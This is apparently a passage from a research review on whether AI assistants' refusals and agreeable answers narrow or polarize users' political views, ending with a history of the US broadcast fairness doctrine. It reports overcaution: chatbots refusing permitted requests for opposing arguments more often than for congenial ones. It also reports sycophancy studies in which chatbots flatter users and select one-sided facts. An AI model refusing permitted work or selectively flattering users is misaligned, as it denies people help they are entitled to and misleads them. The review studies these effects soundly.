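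People showed no preference among articles from non-experts, which fits the discomfort theory because a weak opposing argument poses little threat. In one 1969 experiment, people chose more opposing material when it looked easy to refute. But where the opposing articles were weak, the supporting ones usually were too, so participants may have seen little value in either. Hart and colleagues found that factors linked to defending one's views explained 13% of the variation between groups, and factors linked to accuracy, including usefulness, explained a further 7%. Defensiveness therefore seems to matter more, though most of the variation remains unexplained.

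The average may understate the preference among ordinary adults. In the studies, 84% of the groups were university students, and the few groups drawn from other or mixed populations showed a preference nearly twice as strong. The studies are also old, with a median publication year of 1981.

### What people read and watch

People's online reading appears less partisan than some fears about echo chambers suggest. In *(Almost) Everything in Moderation*, Guess (2021) used browsing data from 2015 and 2016 and found that most Americans had fairly moderate media diets. A small group of partisans accounted for a disproportionate share of the traffic to slanted websites.

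These findings don't really conflict with the laboratory results. A person who picks her own side two times out of three still sees the other side regularly. Most browsing also doesn't involve choosing between labelled political arguments, because people visit a familiar site or read about something else.

Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, point out that research on web browsing leaves out the larger television audience. At a conference covered by PolitiFact, researchers reported that partisan news diets were more common and lasted longer on television than online. But Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, argue that people can be drawn to a channel by its non-political features and then keep watching out of habit, even if they don't fully share its slant.

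Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, examined what American adults saw on Facebook in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics and 14.7% from those on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. But political posts made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, so a like-minded feed consisted mostly of non-political posts, such as family news.

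### Less agreement on Facebook, more CNN on television

Two experiments during the 2020 American election campaign changed what people saw, with different results. Nyhan and colleagues ran one on Facebook with its owner, Meta. For three months, they moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of about half of 23,377 volunteers, which cut such posts from 53.7% to 36.2% of what those people saw. They found no measurable effect on eight outcomes, including hostility toward the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

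The other experiment paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN, which is less favourable to Republicans. Fortune (2022) reports that the 763 participants typically watched about 14 hours of Fox a week. The researchers, Broockman and Kalla, randomly chose more than 300 of them to watch CNN for a month at $15 an hour, and quizzed them on what they saw. These viewers averaged nearly six hours of CNN a week, according to CJR (2022). PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* reports that they learned about the topics CNN covered and became more moderate on them.

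One reason for the difference is that the experiments added different amounts of opposing political content. The Facebook treatment removed about 50 like-minded posts a day, but judging by the published averages, people saw only about 16 more posts a day from sources on the other side. If 7% of those were political, the treatment added roughly one opposing political post a day. The Fox viewers, by contrast, watched about 25 hours of CNN over the month.

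The CNN viewers also learned things they hadn't heard before. Broockman and Kalla describe *partisan coverage filtering*, in which an outlet reports mainly the facts that help its own side. In *Priority Theme Spotlight*, an interview on the website of the research network EGAP, they say that switching channels changed both what viewers believed and which issues they thought important. By contrast, someone who sees fewer posts from like-minded friends may learn nothing new, because neutral posts can take their place.

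The experiments also measured somewhat different things. CNN changed viewers' opinions on the issues it covered, while the Facebook study mostly measured broader attitudes, which are probably harder to change. That difference can't be the whole explanation, because EGAP reports that the CNN viewers' overall political views shifted too. The CNN experiment didn't test the effect of giving up Fox, because the researchers never told participants to stop watching it, according to Truth or Fiction.

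In a newer experiment in Türkiye, described in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) exposed people to online outlets from across the political divide for seven months. Participants went on to use those outlets more, and the researchers found some evidence that participants' views became more moderate.

When someone asks an AI assistant for arguments they disagree with, the answer is more like the CNN treatment than the Facebook one, because it consists entirely of political argument from the other side. But it is much shorter, and the person asked for it, whereas the Fox viewers had to be paid to watch CNN. Broockman told PolitiFact that partisan media are powerful partly because their audiences "don't want to watch alternatives".

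### Questions put to a chatbot

People may ask chatbots more one-sided questions than they ask search engines. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 Americans research healthcare, student debt or sanctuary cities (cities that limit cooperation with immigration enforcement) before writing a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine and others used a chatbot based on GPT-4. Both tools drew on the same balanced set of documents.

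On average, 20.2% of a participant's queries leaned toward the view they already held and 5.2% leaned against it. The rest were mostly neutral. The gap between the two shares was 1.5 percentage points for people using web search and 15 to 16 points for people using the chatbot. Participants made about 3.4 queries each, so probably no more than one in six made any opposing queries.

The comparison with web search may exaggerate the difference, because people using a search engine also chose which results to open, clicking on an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't. In a chat, people may make some of that selection through how they word their questions.

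In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues had the chatbot either favour or oppose the user's view. The gap between supportive and opposing queries was 16 points with a neutral chatbot and grew to 43 when the chatbot favoured the user's view. When it opposed the user's view, the gap was 12 points, not significantly different from the neutral result. A chatbot that agrees with its users may therefore lead them to seek more support for their views, but one that volunteers opposing arguments doesn't seem to make them ask for more of those. If so, volunteering counterarguments is a poor substitute for giving them to people who ask.

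The experiment is weak evidence of how people use chatbots now. The chatbot used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the participants were new to the researchers' system. They were also writing an essay that didn't require them to argue against their own views. More of them would presumably have asked for opposing arguments if they had been preparing for a debate.

### What the usage records leave out

Large collections of real conversations show how often people discuss politics with chatbots, but not how often they ask for arguments they disagree with. Politics came up in 3.9% of the conversations Zu analysed. Aldahoul and colleagues found a similar share, 3.5%, in 42,300 conversations from American users. They also flagged users who asked for the assistant's own position, but not those who asked for one side's argument.

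A researcher could use these records to count requests for arguments the user disagrees with, by finding users who state a view and checking which side they ask about. Based on the shares Zu reports, users took a political position in roughly 19,000 conversations, which is enough for a useful count. However, people who state their politics to a chatbot may be unusually keen on arguing.

Such a count would also depend on when the conversations took place. After the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner in November 2024, the share of American users' political conversations that contained a stated position rose by 8.5 percentage points. Users may therefore reveal their politics to an assistant most clearly when political feeling is strongest.

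Even very rare requests can add up. Zu cites an OpenAI report that ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. If only one message in 10,000 were a request for an argument the user disagrees with, that would be 1.8 million requests a week.

### Whom a refusal stops

Most attempts to widen people's political reading have to overcome their reluctance. When Nyhan and colleagues showed people fewer like-minded posts, they became more likely to click on or respond to the ones they still saw. Someone who asks an assistant for the opposing case is already willing to read it, so answering is an easy way to show them a view they might otherwise miss.

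The effect of refusals on what people hear depends on how often people ask for arguments they disagree with. In the GPT-4 experiment, about four in five one-sided queries favoured the user's own side. The table applies that proportion and the GPT-3.5 refusal rates discussed earlier to 100 one-sided requests. One row uses the rates that Li and colleagues measured on borderline requests, and another uses the lower rates that might apply to everyday ones.

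| | Own-side arguments received | Opposing arguments received | Own-side share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Refusals at the estimated everyday rates | 70 | 16 | 82% |
| Refusals at the borderline-request rates | 46 | 6 | 89% |

Refusing at the rates seen for everyday requests barely changes the mix of arguments, because what people choose to ask for already makes it one-sided. At the rates for borderline requests, refusals remove 14 of the 20 opposing arguments. The results would differ for newer assistants, and a query that leans one way isn't always a request for an argument.

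Some users will probably want the other side's case only to mock or rebut it, since people in the laboratory studies sought opposing material most when they had a practical use for it or thought it would be easy to refute. Someone planning a rebuttal can still learn from a good argument and may find it harder to answer than expected. If the assistant gives them a brief, heavily hedged version instead, they may conclude that the other side has little to say. An open refusal could leave them better informed, because they would at least know that they hadn't heard the argument.

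A refused user can also search the web, reword the request or try another assistant. Someone with a deadline or a strong interest is likely to do so, but a mildly curious person may not bother. In the Facebook experiment, people who saw fewer like-minded posts didn't report making up for them with like-minded media elsewhere. If people don't replace political content they enjoy, they may be even less likely to replace content they find uncomfortable. But the Facebook users may not have noticed anything was missing, whereas a refused user knows he didn't get his answer.

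Telling users to look elsewhere after refusing their request is less helpful in countries where the local press prints only one side. Zu found that politics made up a larger share of chatbot conversations in authoritarian countries (4.0%) than in democratic ones (3.1%), and suggests that chatbots may partly replace scarce or censored information. The difference could also come from who gets access to chatbots in those countries.

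The people who ask for arguments they disagree with may be those who need them least. In the experiments that Hart and colleagues reviewed, closed-minded people strongly preferred their own side, while open-minded people had only a slight preference. People who were confident in their views also avoided the other side less than people who were unsure. If chatbot users behave similarly, many of the most one-sided users will never make such requests, and refusals will mostly affect people who already hear some opposing arguments.

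## Does hearing mostly one side's arguments make people more extreme?

Hearing mostly one side's arguments probably makes people a little more extreme, though much of the harm seems to come from what they don't hear. New arguments from the other side usually move people toward that side, and someone who never hears them keeps the view she had. Extra arguments for her own side may affect her less, perhaps because she already knows many of them. Chatbots designed to agree with users made political views more extreme in one set of experiments but not in another. No one has yet shown that chatbots polarize a whole population.

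Attitudes can polarize in two ways. People may read the same evidence and each become surer of what they already thought, or they may reason sensibly but receive different evidence. An assistant that withholds opposing arguments does little damage if those arguments would only entrench people, but if people move toward whatever arguments they hear, withholding one side's arguments keeps them further apart than they need to be.

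### Two readers, one set of evidence

In 1979 the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper showed 48 students two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Half the students supported capital punishment and half opposed it. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing. Asked how their views had changed, supporters said they favoured the death penalty more than before, and opponents said they opposed it more.

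Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found a similar habit with arguments about gun control and affirmative action. People rated arguments for their own side as stronger and looked for flaws mainly in opposing ones. Views hardened most among people with the strongest opinions and the most political knowledge, who presumably had the most counterarguments ready.

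Some of this is reasonable, because a person with good grounds for a belief should examine a study more closely if it contradicts that belief, just as a doctor would check a surprising test result before acting on it. The worrying claim, that people end up further apart after reading the same mixed evidence, has held up less well.

One problem is that the students in 1979 described how their own views had changed, and people may say that a study strengthened their view when they only mean that they still hold it. Later researchers found polarization on the death penalty when they asked people to report their change, but not when they compared ratings from before and after. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a 1996 paper, distinguishes between people who move from a moderate view to an extreme one and people who start out neutral and settle on a moderate view. Only the first group has polarized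 in the ordinary sense, and the paper concludes that this is a real but infrequent result of reading mixed evidence.

### Why backfire is rare

A stronger version of the worry is the *backfire effect*, in which evidence against a belief makes people hold it more firmly. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that some conservatives became more likely to believe Iraq had weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction stating that it had none.

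Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale, testing corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and found none that backfired. Those were corrections of fact, and people might defend a policy position more stubbornly than a factual belief. Guess and Coppock (2020) tested this with three experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They randomly assigned which evidence people saw, whereas Lord and colleagues had given all their students both studies. Supporters and opponents of each policy generally moved in the direction of the evidence. Guess and Coppock also broke their results down by how extreme people's views were, how important they found the issue, and their ideology and party.

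Alexander Coppock drew this work together in his 2022 book *Persuasion in Parallel*. He argues that people whose views start far apart tend to respond to the same information by moving in the direction it supports, and by similar amounts, so the gap between them stays about the same.

People can find an argument weak, argue against it and still move toward it, as happened in an experiment reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). The researchers had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. They told ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed toward the opposing party. The strongest version of this message included a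 photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

People who saw the strongest warning wrote more in the conversation and argued back more. They still moved 0.86 points toward the economists' view on a scale from 0 to 4, which was 28% less than the 1.20 points for people who saw no warning. Of those who saw the strongest warning, 22% abandoned the mistaken belief altogether, compared with 34% of those who saw none.

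Political arguments on more familiar issues also seem to move people in the intended direction. Aldahoul and colleagues found that models instructed to argue for a liberal or conservative side moved people toward that side. Arguments may still backfire with some people or on some topics, but this is too rare to justify withholding an argument someone has asked for.

### When one side's arguments run short

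If biased reading rarely drives people apart, an unequal supply of arguments becomes a more important possible cause. The classic evidence comes from group discussions. In *Social Psychology*, Myers and Twenge describe how talking with like-minded people tends to strengthen people's existing views.

*Persuasive-arguments theory*, which Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed in the 1970s, explains this without assuming that anyone reasons badly. On this theory, a person's view reflects the balance of the arguments she knows. Suppose three friends favour a carbon tax. They all know the same two arguments for it and the same one against, and each knows another argument for it that the others haven't heard. After they share their arguments, each knows five for the tax instead of three, and still only one against, so all three are likely to favour it more strongly.

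Another explanation is that people shift to impress the group, by taking the admired position a little further than everyone else. The arguments people hear and their wish to impress probably both play a part. In experiments, people shifted when they heard others' arguments without learning where anyone stood, and they also shifted somewhat when they learned where others stood but heard no arguments. A user alone with an assistant has no group to impress, though praise from the assistant may have a similar effect.

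The theory predicts that an argument moves people only if it is new to them. An experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference, gives this some support. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports that information favouring one side strongly affected people's views of the system, while a flattering tone had a smaller effect. Both effects were weaker among people who had come across the system before.

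Most requests for political arguments are about better-known subjects than ranked-choice voting. Someone who supports gun control has probably heard most of the case for it, so another essay on that side may barely change her view. The case against it is more likely to contain something she hasn't considered. If an assistant refuses to make that case, she may not become more extreme, but she misses an argument that might have moderated her view.

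### A worked example

An unequal supply of arguments can push the views of two people further apart even if they reason in exactly the same way. Suppose one user thinks a policy has a 60% chance of working and another thinks it has a 40% chance. There are five arguments on each side, all equally strong and new to both users. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 60% chance is odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

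Each argument for the policy multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each argument against it divides them by 1.5. Only the surplus of one side over the other matters:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times 1.5^{\,(\text{arguments for} \,-\, \text{arguments against})}$$

A user who hears all ten arguments ends up where she started, because the arguments cancel out. If each user hears only the five arguments on her own side, the first user's odds rise from 1.5 to about 11.4, or a 92% chance, and the second user's chance falls to 8%. The gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 84, even though neither has misjudged any argument.

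A real assistant would refuse some requests on both sides. GPT-3.5 refused 42% of the congenial and 72% of the uncongenial borderline requests that Li and colleagues tested. At those rates, a user who asks for all ten arguments gets an average of 2.9 for her own side and 1.4 for the other. That surplus of 1.5 arguments takes the first user to about 73%. The table also shows the result for the lower refusal rates that might apply to everyday requests, 13% and 22%.

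| What each user hears | User who starts at 60% | User who starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| All ten arguments | 60% | 40% |
| Only the five on their own side | 92% | 8% |
| Ten requests at the borderline refusal rates | 73% | 27% |
| Ten requests at the estimated everyday rates | 64% | 36% |

These figures use the average surplus, but individual results would vary by chance. At the borderline rates, about 9% of users would hear more arguments from the other side than from their own and would become less sure of their view.

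The example assumes that the arguments are independent, so that hearing one doesn't weaken the next. In practice, the fifth argument for a policy often repeats part of the first. The example also assumes that users have no other source and that a refusal leaves them with nothing. Relaxing any of these assumptions would usually make the effect smaller.

Refusals can make a user less extreme if she asks mostly for her own side's arguments instead of all ten. Suppose the first user asks for four arguments on her own side and one on the other, roughly the ratio in Sharma and colleagues' experiment with a GPT-4 chatbot. If the assistant answers everything, she gets three more arguments for her side than against it and reaches 84%. At the borderline refusal rates, she gets about 2.3 arguments for her side and 0.3 against, and reaches only 77%, because the refusals take away more of her own side's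 arguments than of the other side's.

In this model, refusals at the borderline rates push a user further toward her own side only if more than about 37% of her requests are for the opposing case, so they polarize people who ask for both sides fairly evenly. However, a user may respond to each side's share of the arguments she hears rather than to the surplus. Refusals could then still make her more extreme, because her own side's share rises from 80% to 89%.

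### Discounting what a filter lets through

A user who knew about the filter could correct for it. In the ten-request case, she hears 2.9 arguments for her side on average and knows that 58% of such requests get through, so she can divide 2.9 by 0.58 to estimate that her side has about five arguments. The same calculation for the other side, 1.4 divided by 0.28, also gives five, so she should go back to 60%. Even without exact figures, she could remember that her own side's arguments reach her more easily and look elsewhere for the rest.

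But she can learn very little from one refusal. Suppose she thinks two possibilities are equally likely: the assistant refuses everyone's requests 57% of the time, the average of the two rates, or it refuses uncongenial ones 72% of the time. After one refusal of an uncongenial request, the chance that it treats her requests unequally rises only from 50% to 56%. A typical set of replies to all ten requests would raise it to about 61%.

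A user sees only her own conversations, so when an assistant refuses to argue for a position, she can't tell whether it refuses everyone unless she opens a new chat and poses as someone from the other side. Whether it does hardly matters for her own beliefs, since she should allow for the missing arguments either way.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) use a computer simulation to show that even perfect reasoning doesn't fully protect people from selected evidence. Their simulated user is unsure whether a claim is true and voices an opinion in each of 100 rounds. The chatbot then presents one of two facts, sometimes chosen at random and sometimes chosen because it best supports what the user has just said. A user who takes the facts at face value multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5 after each one,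 as in the worked example.

Chandra and colleagues counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false. This happened more often as the chatbot selected facts to please her more often, even though every fact was true. It happened much less often when the user knew the chatbot might be doing this and estimated how often it did. Even then, it was more common than with an impartial chatbot once the chatbot pleased her in at least a fifth of its replies. A user who knew the chatbot might be trying to please her was fooled more often by selected true facts than by invented ones, probably because selection is harder to detect.

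The simulation is closer to an assistant that leaves things out without saying so than to one that openly refuses. The simulated user also has no newspapers, friends or second chatbot to check the assistant against, so the results show that the danger exists in principle, but not how common it is.

Real people do discount sources they distrust, but they often distrust the wrong ones. The warnings that DiGiuseppe and Robison used made people resist arguments against their existing beliefs and made them less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. In experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues, people considered chatbots that agreed with them unbiased and chatbots that disagreed with them highly biased. People who judge bias this way will be most suspicious of the arguments they are least likely to have heard.

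### Chatbots that agree with their users

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje's team directly tested whether agreeable chatbots make political views more extreme, using three experiments with 3,285 people. The first assigned people to discuss gun control with one of three versions of GPT-4o or to chat about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). One version had no special instructions, one was told to affirm the person's view, and one was told to question it. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

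Talking with the affirming version made people's views more extreme and more certain, and talking with the questioning version did the opposite. The third experiment separated the effect of a chatbot's facts from that of its validation. One-sided facts accounted for the change in extremity and certainty, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits persuasive-arguments theory, and it suggests that an assistant without flattery would still polarize people if its facts stayed one-sided.

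The model without special instructions is closest to what most people use. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that Rathje's team found no effect of this version on people's political attitudes.

Another experiment found no polarization even when a chatbot tried to strengthen people's views. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people talked with GPT-4 about issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy. When GPT-4 tried to weaken their views, they became less confident, and the effect lasted up to 21 days. When it tried to strengthen their views, their confidence didn't increase. They may have already known the arguments it offered, or they may have been too confident to become much more so. Rathje's team mostly used newer models, which may have supplied more facts that people hadn't heard.

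Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest experiment, with about 1,500 Americans and 30 kinds of decision. Participants said which way they were leaning on each decision, and then some of them discussed it with a chatbot for about three minutes before choosing. The ordinary chatbot raised more considerations for the participant's side than against it, with 62% supporting the way they were leaning. Yet the conversations reduced the gap between people leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of its original size. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to grow.

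A more sycophantic version, in which 77% of the considerations supported the person's leaning, neither widened nor narrowed the gap compared with no conversation. So one-sidedness did affect people's choices. The ordinary chatbot seems to have moderated them because it still mentioned things people had overlooked, while the more sycophantic one mentioned fewer. The share of supporting considerations predicted the effect better than flattery did, which agrees with what Rathje's team found.

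Only one of the 30 decisions was about how much people supported a public policy, a hypothetical one that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. A few others involved political values, such as how much of a winner's prize to give to the loser, or what payment to accept in place of a carbon offset. The one called voting was a game in which people decided whether to pay 30 cents to vote for a policy that would earn them money. Most of the rest were about lotteries, savings, forecasts and similar problems.

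A chatbot should be able to change people's minds more easily about savings than about politics, because they have no party loyalty to defend and probably haven't heard the arguments before. The effect was about the same for moral and non-moral decisions, which is mildly reassuring, but none of the decisions was as divisive as abortion or gun control.

Across decisions, each extra percentage point of considerations supporting the user was associated with about 0.011 standard deviations less moderation. As a rough estimate, the moderating effect would disappear when about 80% of the considerations supported the user, and conversations more one-sided than that would polarize people. For people who mostly request their own side's arguments, the earlier estimate puts the supporting share at 82% at the everyday refusal rates and 89% at the borderline rates. Nobody has tested whether the same relationship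 holds for political arguments. If it does, refusals at the everyday rates would make almost no difference, and those at the borderline rates would widen the gap by about 0.1 standard deviations.

Agreeable chatbots may do more harm when the user is the only source of information. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. Conlon and Schwardmann note that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model were less willing to repair it than people whose model challenged them. When a user describes a quarrel with a friend, the model has only that user's account. If it answers a political question, it could supply facts from other sources.

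### Chatbots that push back

An assistant that argues the other side might affect users' feelings about their opponents as well as their views on a policy. *Affective polarization* is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) studied this gap by having 1,983 American partisans discuss an issue of their choice with GPT-4.1. The chatbot presented itself as either a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with the participant.

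Talking to someone from the other party who agreed with them reduced people's affective polarization by 5.3 points, or 11% of its starting level, compared with talking to someone from their own party who agreed. Talking to someone from their own party who disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, or about 7%, and mostly made people feel cooler toward their own party, not much warmer toward the other. Most of the effects had gone a month later.

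People's positions on the issue hardly depended on which chatbot they talked to. Four exchanges with an agreeable ally left them no more extreme than four with a critic, which is hard to reconcile with the results from Rathje's team. One difference is that Kim and colleagues had the chatbot speak as a fellow partisan or an opponent, so people may have taken its arguments as someone's opinion and given them less weight. An assistant that writes the best case for a position doesn't usually claim to belong to a party, so the effects on people's feelings may not apply to it either.

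Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, came closer to debate practice by asking 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view on subjects such as postal voting and oil drilling. Most argued with a chatbot that took the opposite position, while a small group wrote an essay alone.

People who defended their own view against the chatbot moved 0.20 standard deviations further toward the other side than people who argued against their own view, and their feelings about the two camps also converged more. The researchers had expected the opposite, because teachers often have students argue against their own views to make them more open-minded. Defending their view against the chatbot also moved people's opinions 0.43 standard deviations further than writing an essay for their own side did. The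 likely reason is that the chatbot argued the opposite side from each person, so people who argued against their own view heard more reasons to keep it.

A campaign worker who asks an assistant to play the opponent is in much the same position as the people who defended their own view, so the exchange may make her views more moderate even if she only wants to win the argument.

People who defended their own view against the chatbot ended up 0.35 standard deviations less supportive of democratic norms than those who wrote an essay. People who argued against their own view seemed to become slightly better at seeing other perspectives in the two weeks after the first session. However, Zhu and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis, and one of its comparison groups had only ten people.

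### From the laboratory to the public

The closest thing to evidence about a population comes from Reddit. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) compared millions of comments in the site's largest political forum from before and after ChatGPT's release. Liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative. The average change was large enough to move a typical commenter on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Comments also became less hostile.

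Comments that looked AI-assisted were more likely to echo the post they replied to. This echoing strengthened the commenter's position when the post's author shared their politics and softened it when the author was an opponent. The strengthening was larger, so the forum as a whole became more divided. The change was concentrated among people who commented less often, who also showed the clearest signs of using AI to write.

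This pattern is worrying, but it concerns only what people posted, and someone who pastes in a chatbot's reply may not have changed her mind. The researchers couldn't observe who used AI, so they inferred it from features such as a comment's length and how predictable its wording was. They measured political slant by comparing comments with speeches in Congress. AI-written prose may contain more of the stock phrases that politicians use, which could make a comment look more partisan even if its author's views hadn't changed. Wang and colleagues ran several checks for other explanations, including the 2022 elections, but a comparison over time can't rule out everything else that changed.

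Field experiments avoid that problem, but none has tested whether a chatbot that selectively refuses political requests makes people more extreme. In the eight-week study by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, every participant had a chatbot. The study therefore compares a covertly argumentative chatbot with an ordinary one, and can't show how ordinary chatbots affect political views. No one has reported that the ordinary chatbot refused requests according to the user's politics, either. The Facebook experiment during the 2020 election mostly removed posts that weren't political.

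*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI will more often reinforce people's existing habits than change their politics, partly because most people will continue to follow little political news. This is plausible, and it also limits the damage refusals can do. Suppose one user in twenty asked for all ten arguments on some issue, and refusals at the everyday rates moved each of them 4 points further toward their own side. Users would then move 0.2 points on average, too little for an ordinary opinion survey to detect, even if the refusals mattered to the few who asked.

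## What did fairness rules for broadcasters require, and did they work?

From 1949 to 1987, the American government required radio and television stations to air opposing views on controversial public issues. The rule probably discouraged some stations from covering controversy, and politicians of both parties used it against their critics. Talk radio grew quickly after the repeal and seems to have moved votes toward Republicans, but nobody has separated the effect of the repeal from that of cheap satellite distribution and other changes in radio. Britain still has a similar rule, which requires an appropriate balance rather than an equal one.

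### Two duties

The American rule, called the *fairness doctrine*, grew out of licensing. Stations that share a frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides who may broadcast. It expected licence holders to serve the public in return, and at first it took this to mean that stations shouldn't take sides. *"Chilling" the Internet?* (Hazlett and Sosa, 1998) describes a Boston station that kept its licence around 1940 only because its owner promised to stop broadcasting editorials.

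The FCC changed course in 1949 with *Editorializing by Broadcast Licensees*, a report that followed eight days of hearings. Stations could now argue for their own views if they made room for other people's. The Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine*, a 2011 history, lists two duties:

- A station had to give a reasonable share of its airtime to controversial issues of public importance.
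- When it covered such an issue, it had to give opposing views a reasonable chance to be heard.

A station had to identify the main opposing views and find suitable people to present them, even if no opponent had complained. If nobody would pay for the airtime, the station had to provide it free.

The FCC left most of the details to the station, including which issues to cover, in what format and with which speakers. It asked for "overall fairness", so opposing views didn't have to air in the same programme or get as much time. A station that broadcast an hour against a proposed nuclear plant could meet its duty by interviewing the plant's supporters in several later news bulletins. Opponents couldn't block a programme by refusing to appear on it.

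Enforcement usually began with a complaint from a listener or a campaign group. The FCC asked whether the station had acted reasonably and in good faith, and didn't judge which side had the better argument. If it found a violation, it normally ordered the station to broadcast more of the neglected side. It could also refuse to renew the station's licence. By the 1980s, television licences lasted five years and radio licences lasted seven.

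The FCC enforced the two duties very unequally. By the late 1970s, it had upheld only one complaint that a station had failed to cover an important issue. Almost all its orders were about stations that had left out opposing views. The FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985) cited one case in which the agency had refused to renew a licence over a fairness violation, that of Brandywine Main Line Radio in 1970. An appeal court upheld that refusal on other grounds.

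### Candidates, personal attacks and editorials

People often confuse the fairness doctrine with the equal-time rule, which covers only candidates for office and is still in force. Two other rules applied the doctrine to particular situations.

| Rule | When it applied | What the station owed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness doctrine | The station covered a controversial public issue | A reasonable chance for opposing views, somewhere in its output | The FCC abandoned it in 1987 |
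| Equal time | A candidate appeared on air | Equal opportunities for rivals for the same office | Still in force |
| Personal-attack rule | A programme attacked someone involved in a public issue | Notice within a week, a copy of the broadcast and a chance to reply | A court ordered its repeal in 2000 |
| Political-editorial rule | The station endorsed a candidate | A chance for the other candidates to reply | A court ordered its repeal in 2000 |

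The equal-time rule comes from an act of Congress, so the FCC can't drop it as it dropped the fairness doctrine. In 1959 Congress exempted newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries and live coverage of news events. Without those exemptions, a station that interviewed one candidate on the evening news would have had to offer time to every minor rival.

### From Red Lion to repeal

The case that tested the doctrine began in November 1964 at WGCB, a radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania. In a 15-minute programme, the evangelist Billy James Hargis attacked Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican presidential candidate. Cook asked for free time to reply. The station offered to sell him 15 minutes for $7.50, the price Hargis had paid, but the FCC ruled that it should give Cook the time free. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in its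 opinion that the FCC put the personal-attack rule into its regulations only in 1967, after the dispute began.

The Supreme Court sided with the FCC in 1969, by eight votes to none. Its main reason was that there weren't enough frequencies for everyone who wanted to broadcast, so the government could require those who got one to share it. The audience's right to hear different views outweighed the broadcaster's right to exclude them. The justices called it "speculative" that stations would respond by avoiding controversy, but said they would reconsider if experience showed that the doctrine reduced coverage. Five years later, they struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right of reply in newspapers, partly because editors might stay away from controversy so they wouldn't have to print replies.

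In 1974 the FCC saw no credible evidence that the fairness doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversial issues. By 1985, under a chairman who had publicly criticised broadcast regulation, it had decided that this effect was widespread. It also argued that the public now had so many sources of information that scarcity no longer justified the rule. It didn't repeal the doctrine then, because Congress might have written it into law in 1959. An appeal court ruled in 1986 that Congress hadn't, and in 1987 President Reagan vetoed a bill that would have made the doctrine law. That August the FCC declined to penalise a station in Syracuse, New York, and declared the doctrine unconstitutional.

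An appeal court upheld the FCC's decision in 1989, but on the narrower ground that the agency had the discretion to drop the policy, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Fairness Doctrine Comeback Moving Off the Table* (2007). The judges didn't decide whether the doctrine violated the First Amendment, and the Supreme Court has never overruled its 1969 decision.

### Did the doctrine silence stations?

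In 1985 the FCC argued that broadcasters' duty to present opposing views discouraged them from meeting their other duty, to cover controversial issues. A station risked a complaint about balance whenever it covered a controversial issue, but it almost never drew a complaint for covering very few. A cautious station would therefore cover just enough controversy to keep its licence. The developer of an AI assistant would have a similar incentive to make it refuse political requests if critics punished one-sided answers but ignored refusals.

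Complaints could be expensive even for stations that won. A television station in Spokane, Washington, spent at least $20,000 on lawyers over 20 months before the FCC cleared it. The city's three television stations together made about $494,000 in profit in 1972, so the bill was roughly an eighth of the average station's profit that year. NBC spent about $100,000 over four years defending an award-winning documentary on abuses in private pensions.

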